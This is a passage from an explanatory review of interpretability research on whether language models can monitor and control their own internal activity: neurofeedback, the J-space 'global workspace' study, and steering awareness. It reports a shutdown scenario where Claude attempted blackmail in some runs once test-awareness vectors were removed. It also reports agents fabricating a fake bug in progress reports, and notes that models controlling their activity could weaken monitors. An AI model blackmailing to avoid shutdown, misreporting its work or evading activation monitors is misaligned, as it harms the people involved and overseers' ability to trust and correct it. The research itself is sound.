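1. The researchers chose a layer and used half of the sentences to find a direction *w* in that layer's activity.
2. They ran the model on each of the other sentences, averaged the residual stream over the sentence's tokens to get a vector *h*, and computed the sentence's position along the direction, *a* = *w*·*h*.
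3. They labelled the sentence 1 if *a* was above the median and 0 if it was below.
4. They put up to 256 labelled sentences into a prompt, and told the model that the labels scored "the activation of your brain" when it spoke each sentence.
5. They then gave the model a new sentence and asked for its label, or named a label and asked the model to imitate it.

The experiment used two kinds of direction. One, which I will call the moral direction, came from a classifier trained to separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. The others were principal components. The first component is the direction along which the activity varies most from sentence to sentence, and each later component captures as much as possible of the remaining variation. Most components were only weakly related to the moral direction and had no clear meaning.

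Llama 3.1 8B reported the labels more accurately as the number of examples grew. It learned the moral direction fastest and reported it best. It also did fairly well on the principal components, better on the early ones than the late ones. Li and colleagues concluded that models can monitor only a small subset of their internal activity, and that a direction is easier to monitor if it has a clear meaning or accounts for much of the variation.

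### What the sentences give away

The labels came from the model's activity, which depended on the sentences. If most sentences labelled 1 are about helping people and most labelled 0 are about stealing, anyone can guess the next sentence's label from its topic, without seeing the model's activity. Lindsey made this objection to the reporting task, and Singh and colleagues tested it.

The researchers first trained simple classifiers to predict the principal-component labels from the model's input vectors alone. These vectors represent the tokens before the first layer processes them. The researchers averaged them over each sentence, so the classifiers received information about roughly which words it contained, but nothing that the model had computed about them. With the same number of examples, the classifiers matched or beat the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

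Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before training the classifier that defines the moral direction. This made the direction arbitrary, but every sentence still had a position along it, so a model that could read its own activity could in principle have reported the label. Accuracy fell close to what a model would get by always giving the more common label.

The shuffling result is the weaker of the two. Li and colleagues had already found that models do worse on directions without a clear meaning, so a model with access to only part of its activity might also fail on an arbitrary direction. The result from the input vectors shows that a model could have done the original task without any access to its internal activity. It doesn't show that the models lacked access, since a method that uses such access could be equally accurate. Singh and colleagues accept that a better version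 of the task might still demonstrate privileged access.

Another of Li and colleagues' results fits the sceptical reading. They trained a classifier on a model's activity, and it predicted the labels much more accurately than the model did. The models performed about as well as a classifier given only the words, which we would expect if they were working from the sentences.

Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues of conflicts between a model's learned knowledge and claims in its prompt. For example, a model that has learned that the capital of France is Paris might be given a prompt stating that it is Rome. The study measured how strongly each answer showed up in the model's activity, sorted the values into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on only the input vectors for two names,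 such as "France" and "Rome", with no indication that the prompt contained a false claim.

| Accuracy in predicting the strength of | The model itself | Classifier that saw two names |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer in Llama 3 70B | 46% | 50% |
| The false answer in Llama 3 70B | 54% | 55% |
| The true answer in Gemma 3 27B | 48% | 57% |
| The false answer in Gemma 3 27B | 42% | 50% |

The comparison shows that the names alone carry enough information for a classifier to match the models' performance. The classifiers weren't necessarily better at the task, since they learned from about 450 examples and the models from only 30. Singh and colleagues suspect that the useful clue is something simple, such as how common a name is.

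### Choosing words and shifting activity

The control half of Li and colleagues' experiment has two versions. In explicit control, the model writes a new sentence in imitation of label 0 or label 1. In implicit control, the researchers supply a random sentence as the model's reply, so the model can't affect the score through its choice of words. In both versions they measured the activity on the sentence and compared the two instructions:

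*d* = (*a*₁ − *a*₀) / *s*,

where *a*₁ and *a*₀ are the average positions along the direction when the model has to imitate label 1 and label 0, and *s* is the standard deviation within each group. If *d* is 0, the instruction made no difference. If *d* is 1 and the scores follow bell curves, a score from the first group will be higher than one from the second about 76% of the time.

Explicit control worked for the moral direction, and worked better with more examples, in deeper layers and in larger models. Llama models did better than Qwen models of similar size, and Llama 3.1 70B could sometimes push its activity further along the direction than ordinary sentences did. Implicit control followed much the same pattern, but its effects were much smaller and were close to zero in the early layers. Most of the explicit effect must therefore have come from the words the models chose.

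In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model has any advantage in choosing words that affect its own activity. One model wrote a sentence, a second model processed it, and the first model saw a score computed from the second model's activity. The first model had 20 turns to raise or lower the score. The researchers used 42 different scoring rules, most of them designed to be hard to guess from the text, and scaled the scores so that 100 points covered nearly the whole range for ordinary sentences.

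When Gemma 4 31B wrote sentences to move its own scores, it moved them by 24 points, and Qwen3.5 27B moved its own by 11. The other three models moved theirs by no more than a point. But Gemma and Qwen moved other models' scores by similar amounts. Neither did significantly better on itself than its skill with other models predicted, so the experiment found no evidence that they used their own activity to choose their sentences.

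In implicit control, the model doesn't choose the words, but Lindsey points out that its activity may still shift as a by-product of preparing to write. For example, if the sentences labelled 1 describe acts of kindness and the model has to imitate label 1, it will prepare to write something kind. If the researchers then supply a sentence about cheating in an exam, the model's activity at each word still reflects what it was preparing to write next, which may include words about kindness. The score would then move in the right direction without the model trying to change its activity.

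An instruction to move one direction might also move many others, so Li and colleagues divided the effect on the targeted component by the average effect on all the components they measured. The ratio was above 1 for components up to the 32nd and below 1 from the 128th on, so they estimate that models can control between 32 and 128 dimensions. However, prompts that targeted an early component usually moved it less than prompts that targeted something else. This is odd if the model had found the right direction and was pushing along it, but less surprising if it was preparing a certain kind of sentence, which would differ from other sentences in many ways at once.

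### Copying one thing while thinking of another

Lindsey tried to separate thinking about a word from preparing to say it. He asked Claude models to write out a given sentence, and nothing else, while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In the comparison condition, he told them not to think about the word.

To measure how strongly a model represented the word, he used the concept vectors from his injection experiments. At each token of the copied sentence, he computed the cosine similarity between the model's activity *x* and the concept vector *v*:

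cos(*x*, *v*) = *x*·*v* / (|*x*| |*v*|).

This is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. As a baseline, he also computed it for the vectors of other words unrelated to the task.

Activity at a layer about two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1 clearly resembled the "aquariums" vector when the model was told to think about aquariums, and resembled it much less when the model was told not to. The resemblance spiked at particular tokens, with no obvious pattern, and varied a good deal with the choice of sentence and word.

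When told to think about a word, all of the Claude models represented it above baseline and more strongly than when told not to think about it. This difference was typically larger in the older and less capable models.

A larger gap may not mean better control, though. In the Claude 3 models, the word's representation was still above baseline in the last layer, where it could affect what the model wrote. In newer models such as Opus 4.1, it had faded to baseline by that layer. Lindsey compares the representation in the older models to an impulse to speak and calls the one in the newer models "silent". Part of the older models' gap may therefore reflect a stronger tendency to say the word.

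The wording of the request mattered less than whether it gave the model a reason to think about the word. When Lindsey promised a reward or threatened a punishment for thinking about the word, Opus 4.1 responded much as it did to direct instructions to think or not think about it. The gap between the positive and negative versions shrank or disappeared when the prompt only mentioned the word in a statement, such as "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums", so the model was evidently not just reacting to a "don't" near the word.

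Lindsey acknowledges that his experiment is still open to the objection he raised against Li and colleagues. An instruction to think about aquariums may make a model prepare to talk about them, even if it has been told not to. The fading in the last layer shows that Opus 4.1 can represent the word without being about to say it, but the activity in the middle layers could still come from the mechanism models use to choose a topic.

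The evidence that models can suppress a thought is weaker than the evidence that they can raise one. Most of the models Lindsey tested still represented a word above baseline when told not to think about it. They represented it less than when told to think about it, but the instruction to think about it might have produced the whole difference. To show suppression, a researcher has to compare "don't think about aquariums" with a prompt that mentions aquariums but gives no instruction about whether to think about them.

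A broader study by Kowalski and colleagues, summarised by Baldelli and colleagues, gives better evidence of suppression. When asked to think about a concept, nearly every model made it easier to detect in its activity. When models were asked not to think about it, the concept was about as detectable as if the prompt had never mentioned it. Researchers have also tested both kinds of instruction on the J-space, the set of representations that dispose a model to say particular words.

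### Directing a state and regulating it

These experiments show that an instruction can direct a model's activity, but not that the model checked how strongly it was representing aquariums and adjusted. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the results could involve control of the object level without monitoring of it.

Lindsey suggests that some attention heads carry information about earlier words forward to later positions whatever the instruction is, which would explain why "aquariums" never quite disappears from the model's internal state. An instruction to think about the word could mark the coming sentence as important, so that these heads fetch more information about the word. He suspects that this mechanism developed for ordinary requests to talk about a topic. It would strengthen "aquariums" without any part of the model tracking by how much, and Lindsey accepts that this kind of control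 may not require introspective awareness.

Li and colleagues call their experiment neurofeedback, but it doesn't test for adjustment either. The model is given labels for other sentences, makes one attempt and gets no feedback on it. In a human neurofeedback experiment, the person sees the score change and can drop a strategy that isn't working.

To show that a model can use feedback to regulate an internal state, an experiment has to give the model a score after each attempt and let it try again. The text must stay the same throughout, or the model could raise the score by finding better words. The scoring rule should be hidden from the model, and the researchers need to repeat the procedure with the rule reversed. If the model is using the scores, its activity should then move in the opposite direction.

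*In-Context Neurofeedback* tested this by having a model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and try to maximise a score that it saw after each turn. A probe read the model's activity and estimated the probability *p* that, for instance, the sentence was positive rather than negative. Under one rule the score was 100*p*, rounded down, and under the other it was 100 minus that. In a third condition, the scores were random.

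The researchers tested two Llama and two Qwen models with probes for sentiment, morality and truth. In the middle layer, the sentiment probe's output rose over the turns under all three rules, including the one with random scores. With only the first rule, the researchers could have mistaken this drift for control. Some differences between the rules were statistically significant, but they were small and didn't hold across models and datasets.

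Baldelli and colleagues ran a similar test on ten models, with their 42 scoring rules. They kept the rule the same and reversed the goal, so that the model had to maximise the score in some sessions and minimise it in others. They inserted the fixed sentence as the model's reply in each of 30 turns, so the model itself wrote nothing. For each goal they calculated the effect of real scores compared with random ones, and then took the difference:

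control = (effect when maximising) − (effect when minimising).

In a hypothetical example, real scores raise the activity by 5 points when the goal is to maximise it and by 4 points when the goal is to minimise it. Only 1 point depends on the goal, so the 5-point rise alone would overstate the model's control.

Seven of the ten models showed no control. The other three, Qwen3.5 27B, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, separated the two goals by up to 2 points on the 100-point scale. This effect was statistically reliable but only about a tenth of what Gemma and Qwen had achieved by choosing their words. Telling the models how the score worked rarely helped. If models could control their internal activity well, monitors that read it would be less trustworthy, but so far this ability looks small and rare.

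The result for the three models is the best evidence here that a model can use feedback to adjust its activity, because neither word choice nor a general drift can explain it. But in these experiments the probe does the monitoring and the model reads the scores as text. Even a large effect would not show that the model can tell for itself what state it is in, because it could learn to respond usefully to the scores alone.

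To test whether a model can regulate an internal state by monitoring it, researchers would have to withhold any external score of that state. They could tell a model to keep thinking about aquariums while it copies a sentence, then use steering to weaken the "aquariums" representation partway through, without changing the text. If the model only follows the instruction, it would not adjust, and the representation would stay below its earlier level for as long as the steering lasted. If it monitors the representation, it should respond by strengthening it again. Researchers would still have to rule out ordinary processing that happens to compensate, such as attention heads retrieving the word from the prompt again at every token.

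## The case for one shared set of representations behind report and control

Researchers have mostly tested report and control in separate experiments, which can't show whether the two depend on the same representations. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied both with one method in several of Anthropic's Claude models. They argue that the representations a model can put into words are also the ones it can call up on instruction and use in silent reasoning, which would mean that report and control depend on the same representations.

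### Global workspace theory

The idea comes from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars put forward in 1988. On this theory, the brain has many specialised systems, such as those for vision, movement and language, that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. A small shared workspace connects them. When information enters the workspace, all the other systems receive it, including those that produce speech. You adjust your balance on a chair without being able to say how, because that information stays in one system. When you notice the chair wobbling, information about the wobble has entered the workspace, so you can mention it, shift your weight or look for a screwdriver.

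In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is nothing more than its entering the workspace. They helped develop the neural version of global workspace theory, and Anthropic invited them to comment on the research. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. They use the theory for its predictions about function. It predicts that workspace content should be reportable, open to deliberate control, usable in step-by-step reasoning and readable by many different processes, and that routine processing should not need the workspace.

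### The Jacobian lens

The researchers began with reportability. They looked for internal states that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later, across many contexts. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the residual stream at one layer would change the model's output. Let *x*ₛ be the residual stream vector at that layer and at position *s*, and let *y*ₜ be the vector that leaves the last layer at position *t*. The lens for that layer is the average

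*J* = E[∂*y*ₜ / ∂*x*ₛ]

over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text, over the positions *s* in each prompt, and over all positions *t* from *s* onwards. The term in brackets is a Jacobian matrix, a table showing how much each number in *y*ₜ changes for a small change in each number in *x*ₛ.

The averaging removes effects that depend on a particular context. For example, when the prompt is a question about how many legs a spider has, a state that represents "spider" pushes the model towards saying "8". Hardly any of the 1,000 prompts are about a spider's legs, so this effect largely averages out, leaving the state's general tendency to make the model say "spider".

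To read a state *x*, the researchers compute

lens(*x*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jx*)),

where *W* is the matrix with which the model turns its final vector into a score for each token, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the state disposes the model to say. Leaving out *J* gives the logit lens that Lederman and Mahowald used, which is less reliable in earlier layers because it doesn't correct for differences in how the layers represent things.

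Each token has its own J-lens vector, a direction in the residual stream that favours that token. There are more of these vectors than the residual stream has dimensions, so in combination they could describe almost any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space more narrowly, as the states that a small number of J-lens vectors can form without subtraction:

*x* = *c*₁*v*₁ + *c*₂*v*₂ + … + *c*ₖ*v*ₖ, with no *c* below 0.

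*k* is usually 25 or less, since about 25 vectors are meaningfully active at once. Any real state is then the sum of the nearest point in the J-space (its J-space part) and a remainder. The J-space part accounts for at most about 10% of the variance in a model's activity. It has readable content only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Earlier readouts are mostly noise, and later ones mainly show the token the model is about to write.

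The lens can only label concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection", for instance, appears as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not appear at all.

### Changing what a model reports

In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the "Soccer" vector's contribution with an equal amount of "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, contrasts this with editing a scoreboard, which would not affect the game.

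The selection method partly guarantees this result, because the researchers chose these vectors for their effect on the model's words. They therefore built concept vectors without the lens, using Lindsey's method. They split each vector into its J-space part and the remainder, scaled both parts to the same size, and repeated the swap with each. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. Swapping this part still put the replacement item among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

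The remainder might have worked indirectly, by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space. To check this, the researchers swapped the remainder while holding the relevant J-space coordinates at their normal values, and the swap's effect fell to zero. This kind of test can expose causal bypassing, and here it suggests that the concept affected the model's report only through the J-space.

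Even so, the lens splits a vector by its effect on words, so we should expect the part that affects words to affect reports. The comparison shows how small that part is, but only other tasks can show that it affects anything besides reports.

The researchers also repeated a version of Lindsey's injection experiment. They wrote the start of the model's answer, which claimed that it had detected an injected thought. The model's most likely guess at the thought was "elephant", a common false alarm in Lindsey's experiments too. The lens showed that the word was already active while the model was reading the prompt, so the guess may have reflected a real state that nobody had injected. When the researchers injected the vector for "lightning" throughout the user's message, the model named lightning instead, without mentioning it earlier in the answer.

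The model named the injected concept on most trials. Lederman and Mahowald had suspected that correct names come from the injection steering the answer as the model writes it, but here the injection ended before the answer began, so the content evidently travelled forward from the prompt. The naming rate fell from 54% to 9% when the researchers removed the 1% of attention heads in the workspace layers that best carry J-space content between positions. Removing random heads from the same layers did not reduce it. Because the researchers had supplied the claim of detection, the experiment tests only whether the model can identify the concept.

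### Spiders, ants and silent reasoning

The view that the J-space does more than produce reports rests mainly on questions with an unspoken middle step. One prompt read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to work out that the animal is a spider before it can say how many legs it has. The researchers intervened on that step as follows (the amounts are invented):

1. They ran the prompt and the model answered "8". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer.
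2. They measured how much of the activity lay along the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant". Suppose the amounts were 5 and 0.5.
3. They exchanged the two amounts at every position and left everything else alone, so that the new activity was *x* − 4.5*v*(spider) + 4.5*v*(ant).
4. They let the model carry on from there, and its answer changed to "6".

The text never mentioned an ant, and the swap did not insert the answer directly. But the "ant" vector might overlap with the one for "6", in which case the swap would have inserted the answer indirectly. To test this, the researchers swapped either the middle step or the answer itself, starting at different layers. The middle-step swap took effect about 17% earlier, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up its number of legs. On 50 questions of this type, swapping the middle step produced the matching new answer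 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has done the one independent check so far. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of invited responses, he reproduced the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. On some of the prompts he looked at, however, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the middle step, so the argument from timing may not hold for every question.

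Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space matters more for reasoning than the rest of the activity, again using vectors built without the lens. For each middle step, such as "China", they averaged the model's activity over prompts that hinted at it in different ways, then subtracted the average over all middle steps. They split these vectors as before. The table shows the results alongside those for report.

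| What the researchers swapped | Report: new item in the top five answers | Reasoning: new answer comes first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with re-entry into the J-space blocked | 0% | 6% |

The two columns use different measures of success, so values can be compared only within a column. The remainder had a substantial effect on reasoning, but most of that effect disappeared when the concept could not re-enter the J-space. This is stronger evidence than the results in the report column, because the definition of the lens does not require the intermediate steps of a calculation to take the form of words the model might say.

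A shared store should also serve many uses. In prompts about France's capital, language and continent, the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of France with that of China, and the same swap changed each answer to the right one for China. Anthropic argues that if the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one answer. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, however, only 76 of 192 swaps made the new answer the model's top choice, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may not capture how it represents them.

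Some of the unspoken steps were decisions. In one task, the model saw its past choices between A and B and was told whether the last outcome had made it happy or sad. It had to consider whether to repeat its last choice or switch, and answer with one letter. The lens showed words like "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one, and swapping them reversed the choice in both directions. The J-space can therefore carry a plan to change course. But the feedback came from the prompt, so the model did not have to monitor itself.

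In another experiment, a single intervention changed both what a model reported and what it did. Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. The J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early on. The model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test in 71% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the J-lens vectors for "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and related words, the model called the scenario a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

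This fits a shared set of representations, but the model wrote its reasoning before it acted, so it may have behaved well partly because it had read its own remark about a test. The judgement was also about the scenario, not the model's own state. The model still refused in 93% of runs after the removal, so its good behaviour did not depend only on recognising the test.

### Holding a thought on instruction

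To test control, Gurnee and colleagues used a copying task much like Lindsey's. Sonnet 4.5 copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" across a range of layers. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". The model copied the sentence and wrote nothing about fruit or arithmetic. It had evidently done some of the calculation while copying, so the effect goes beyond repeating a word from the instructions.

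The next experiment compared an instruction to think about something, an instruction to ignore it, and no instruction. With no instruction, the concept almost never appeared in the lens. With "Think about X", it appeared on a substantial fraction of trials. With "Ignore X", it appeared less often than that, but more often than with no instruction. People show a similar effect when told not to think of a white bear.

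As in Lindsey's experiment, though, the fairer comparison is with a prompt that only mentions X. Just mentioning a concept can make it appear almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it, so telling the model to ignore the concept probably does reduce it. The instruction "don't think about X" worked less well than "ignore X".

A model can also load something into the J-space because a question calls for it. Researchers gave a model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model gave an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When they asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared in the lens at three positions in the passage. The model used the grammatical fact both times, but the question determined whether that fact took a reportable form. The researchers have not found the mechanism that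 determines what enters the J-space. They report that similar instructions do not change how a text is represented outside the J-space, which is the main evidence that this kind of control is specific to it.

### What works without the J-space

The same study contains evidence that a good deal of processing bypasses the shared store. The researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space at the positions of the question that went with it:

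- Asked which language the passage was in, the model said French.
- Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez.
- Asked to continue the passage, it went on in fluent Spanish.
- Asked whether a passage with a French sentence in the middle switched languages, it still answered yes.

Across eight passages, the first two kinds of answer changed with the swap on essentially every trial, while the last two hardly changed. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks, so a concept's presence in the J-space does not show that the model is using it.

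The last result matters most for metacognition because noticing a change is a basic form of monitoring, even though the change here was in the text. The model's verbal report, "yes", did not depend on the J-space's label for the language. It may still have depended on other J-space content, such as a representation of a switch. The experiment also left the positions of the passage untouched, so the model could have detected the odd sentence while reading it. The result therefore rules out one J-space representation as the source of the answer, but not the whole J-space.

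Line lengths separate use from report more clearly. A model that continues a text with lines of fixed width has to track how many characters are in each line. The model broke its lines in about the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the lens, and changing J-space numbers in the forties to numbers in the sixties had no effect. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same change moved the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the change moved the answer from "F" to "S". The model could therefore use the count in a form it couldn't report from, and could produce a reportable form when asked.

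In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, except those for words the model was about to say, so that they would disturb its reasoning and not just its output. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unspoken middle step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the unaltered Haiku 4.5. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions, sentiment judgements and extracting answers from a passage. Performance on grade-school maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it could reread the steps instead of carrying them internally.

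Anthropic's researchers removed ten of the roughly 25 J-space vectors active at once, so Anthropic overstates the removal when it describes it as deleting the J-space entirely. Some of the surviving abilities may rely on the remaining vectors. The removal also damaged ordinary reasoning, which fits a shared set of representations better than a dedicated monitor.

The removal also affected how models describe experience. When the researchers asked for a stream of consciousness, the altered models still wrote fluently, but their writing was flat and mechanical. Their descriptions of other people's experiences, such as opening a letter after years of silence, became flat too. The J-space therefore seems to support experiential language in general, and the flatter self-descriptions are not evidence that the original ones were introspective.

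### Naming a concept and avoiding it

Report and control can also be separated within the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache suggested adapting a psychology test in which a person must hold back an obvious answer, and Anthropic's researchers ran it. They gave Claude passages that each implied a concept without naming it. One passage mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, which point to France. They then asked Claude either to name the country or to name a different one. The researchers removed the J-lens vector for the implied concept from either the early or the late workspace layers.

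Removing the representation of "France" from the late layers made Claude less likely to say the word, whether it was told to name the country or to avoid naming it. Removing it from the early layers barely affected Claude's ability to name the country when asked, but made Claude fail about five times as often when told to avoid the word. The model seems to need an early representation of the answer to hold it back but not to give it, perhaps because later layers can work out the country again from other activity.

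This is close to a double dissociation, since avoidance depends on the early representation and naming on the late one. Both abilities use the same kind of representation of the same concept, but at different stages, so "one shared store" is too simple if it means a single state that both abilities use at the same moment. The test also covers only control over a word, and it is not yet known whether correcting faulty reasoning depends on the early layers in the same way.

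### Training what a model would say if interrupted

If silent reasoning uses representations of things a model might say, then changing what it would say should change how it reasons, even when nobody asks it to say anything. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction on Haiku 4.5 with a method they call counterfactual reflection training:

1. They sampled 10,000 tasks, had the model start on each, and cut it off partway through.
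2. They added a question that asked it to reflect, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They had the original model write a reflection of two to four paragraphs with the help of principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave.
4. They removed the principles from the examples and trained the model to produce the reflection, without training it on any of the work that came before.

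The tests did not prompt the model to reflect. One test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and then inserted a fake one. The model had to write a progress report, which a grader scored from 0 for admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting the bug as real. Another test used 100 role-plays in which the model had hidden instructions to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating a legal risk to win a larger fee. A score of 0 meant the model refused and told the user about the instructions, and a score of 1 meant it promoted the hidden agenda.

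After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" became more active in the J-space while the model was still reading the test prompts. The researchers then removed the J-lens vectors for these words from both the original and the trained model.

| Average dishonesty score | Original | Original, vectors removed | Trained | Trained, vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bugs | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
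| Deceptive role-plays | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Removing the vectors undid most of the improvement on the fabricated bugs and did not affect the original model. Training had lowered the score by 0.18, and only 0.03 of that difference remained after the removal. The role-plays give weaker support. The trained model's score rose by 0.18, but the original model also got worse, by 0.10, so some of the rise was probably a general effect of losing those vectors. The gap between the two models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the benefit must have come from other words in the J-space or from changes that the lens does not detect.

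The fabrication result is good evidence that a disposition to say something and a tendency to act on it can share representations. The result could occur without the model noticing that it is being dishonest, because a stronger representation of honesty might make honest wording more likely, much as adding a steering vector would.

### Where the parallel with people breaks down

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery of the J-space "a landmark in consciousness research". They accept that its contents are reportable and limited in number, that many circuits read them, that the same representation can serve many tasks, and that deliberate reasoning depends on them while routine processing does not. In their terms, the J-space meets the condition of global availability. They see only preliminary signs of a second condition, self-monitoring, in which a system gathers information about itself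 and uses it in its reasoning.

Dehaene and Naccache also find that important features of the human workspace are missing or unproven in the model. One is ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing jump in brain activity when a person becomes aware of something. After reading their first draft, the Anthropic team tested for ignition by blending the input vectors of two country names and placing the blend at the end of sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the activity followed the proportions of the blend. From about the start of the workspace layers, it settled near one country or the other and flipped sharply between them. Dehaene and Naccache consider this suggestive but say that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". The sharp change also appeared in the model's activity as a whole, so it is not unique to the J-space.

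Another worry was that 25 concepts is far more than the three or four items people can usually hold in mind. Many of the 25 are near-synonyms or aspects of one topic, however, and when a model read a list of unrelated words, about six were present at any point across all the layers, with only one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache therefore think the true capacity is lower, though they doubt that its limits match human ones.

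Other differences come from how the models are built. The brain's workspace keeps itself active through loops between brain areas, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token and does nothing between inputs. Its layers and the text it writes may partly make up for the lack of loops. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. The human workspace is thought to have dedicated cells, while the J-space consists of directions within the same activity that carries everything else. Dehaene and Naccache think this last difference does not matter to whether a machine could have a workspace.

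In the *External commentary*, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study AI consciousness, distinguish a privileged set of representations from a unified stream. Each representation in a privileged set could become reportable and influence reasoning by its own mechanism, whereas common mechanisms would control what enters a unified stream and what happens to it next. The four think the evidence that the J-space is a privileged set is strong, but the evidence that it is a unified stream is incomplete. The lens selects directions with large effects on later processing, so finding that those directions are widely influential does not show that they work together.

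### A shared medium and a shared monitor

Whether the J-space is a set or a stream, it could serve as a shared medium, meaning representations on any subject that several processes can read. A shared monitor would be more specific. It would represent how the model's own processing is going, and both the model's reports and its corrections would depend on it. Gurnee and colleagues give good evidence for a shared medium in the tasks they studied, but that evidence does not establish a shared monitor.

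Most of the reported J-space content is first-order. In the question about webs, the "spider" representation is about the animal. One process can read this representation and produce "8". If someone asks what the model is thinking about, another process can read it and produce "a spider". The second answer would be a correct report caused by the state it describes, but the model need not represent the fact that it is thinking about a spider. Control can work the same way. A model that has to avoid naming France can use its representation of France to make that word less likely, without representing its own inclination to say it.

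The same would be true of Carmen's money in the doctored arithmetic problem. Suppose the wrong figure of $89 and the right figure of $33 both enter the J-space. The model could report both when asked, and could continue with $33 because it fits the problem better. Destroying the J-space would prevent both the report and the correction, even though the model had never represented itself as having made a mistake.

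Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that J-space representations may be either second-order or just more accessible first-order ones. In the citrus experiment, the lens showed "orange" but also words such as "thinking", "focused" and "imagery". These words could describe what the model was doing or the task itself, since the prompt had told it to concentrate.

The best candidate for evidence of monitoring comes from failed suppression. The researchers told a model not to think about one of 40 things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. The concept nearly always appeared in the lens anyway. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared on 93% of trials, and "damn" on 82%. Before post-training, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. Anthropic writes that Claude seems to notice when its control fails, but the research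 paper calls the result only a tentative trace of metacognition.

The paper's caution is justified because suppression almost always failed, so the words might be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure. People often write about how hard it is not to think of something, and a model could have learned to expect failure whenever it reads such an instruction. If the words tracked the model's state, they should disappear on trials where suppression succeeded. For the state to serve as a monitor that guides control, changing it would also have to affect whether the model tried again.

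Dehaene and Naccache take the difference that post-training makes as a sign that it added self-monitoring to an existing workspace. On that reading, a model can have the workspace without the monitor. Another experiment gives some reason to doubt that the monitor does much once it is there. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options with no agreed right answer, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. They then wrote the start of its answer so that it picked the option it had earlier rejected. "BUT" in capitals became strongly active in the J-space, far more than when they made it choose its preferred option. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the rejected option, so a sign of conflict in the J-space is not enough to make a model object. Other conflict words, such as "false" and "despite", also appeared when the researchers made the model state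 a factual error, but in those cases it nearly always corrected itself or ended its turn.

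## The case for separate mechanisms: noticing without resisting, and correcting without reporting

If a model's reports and corrections depended on the same monitor, training it to detect steering (interference with its activity) might also help it resist steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) tested this in *Steering Awareness* and found that models trained to detect steering became easier to steer. In other experiments, a model that steering had pushed off topic sometimes stopped and returned to the question, although nobody had trained it to detect anything. These results suggest that noticing and correcting are separate abilities, but each result has other possible explanations.

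### Training models to report an injection

Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which means that they trained the finished models further on examples of one task. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to add to them. They made vectors for 500 concepts much as Lindsey had, and injected them at the last token of a prompt, about two thirds of the way through the layers. The prompt asked whether the model detected an injected thought. The examples were of four kinds:

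- Half contained an injection, which the model learned to report and name.
- A quarter contained an injection and a prompt that suggested a different concept.
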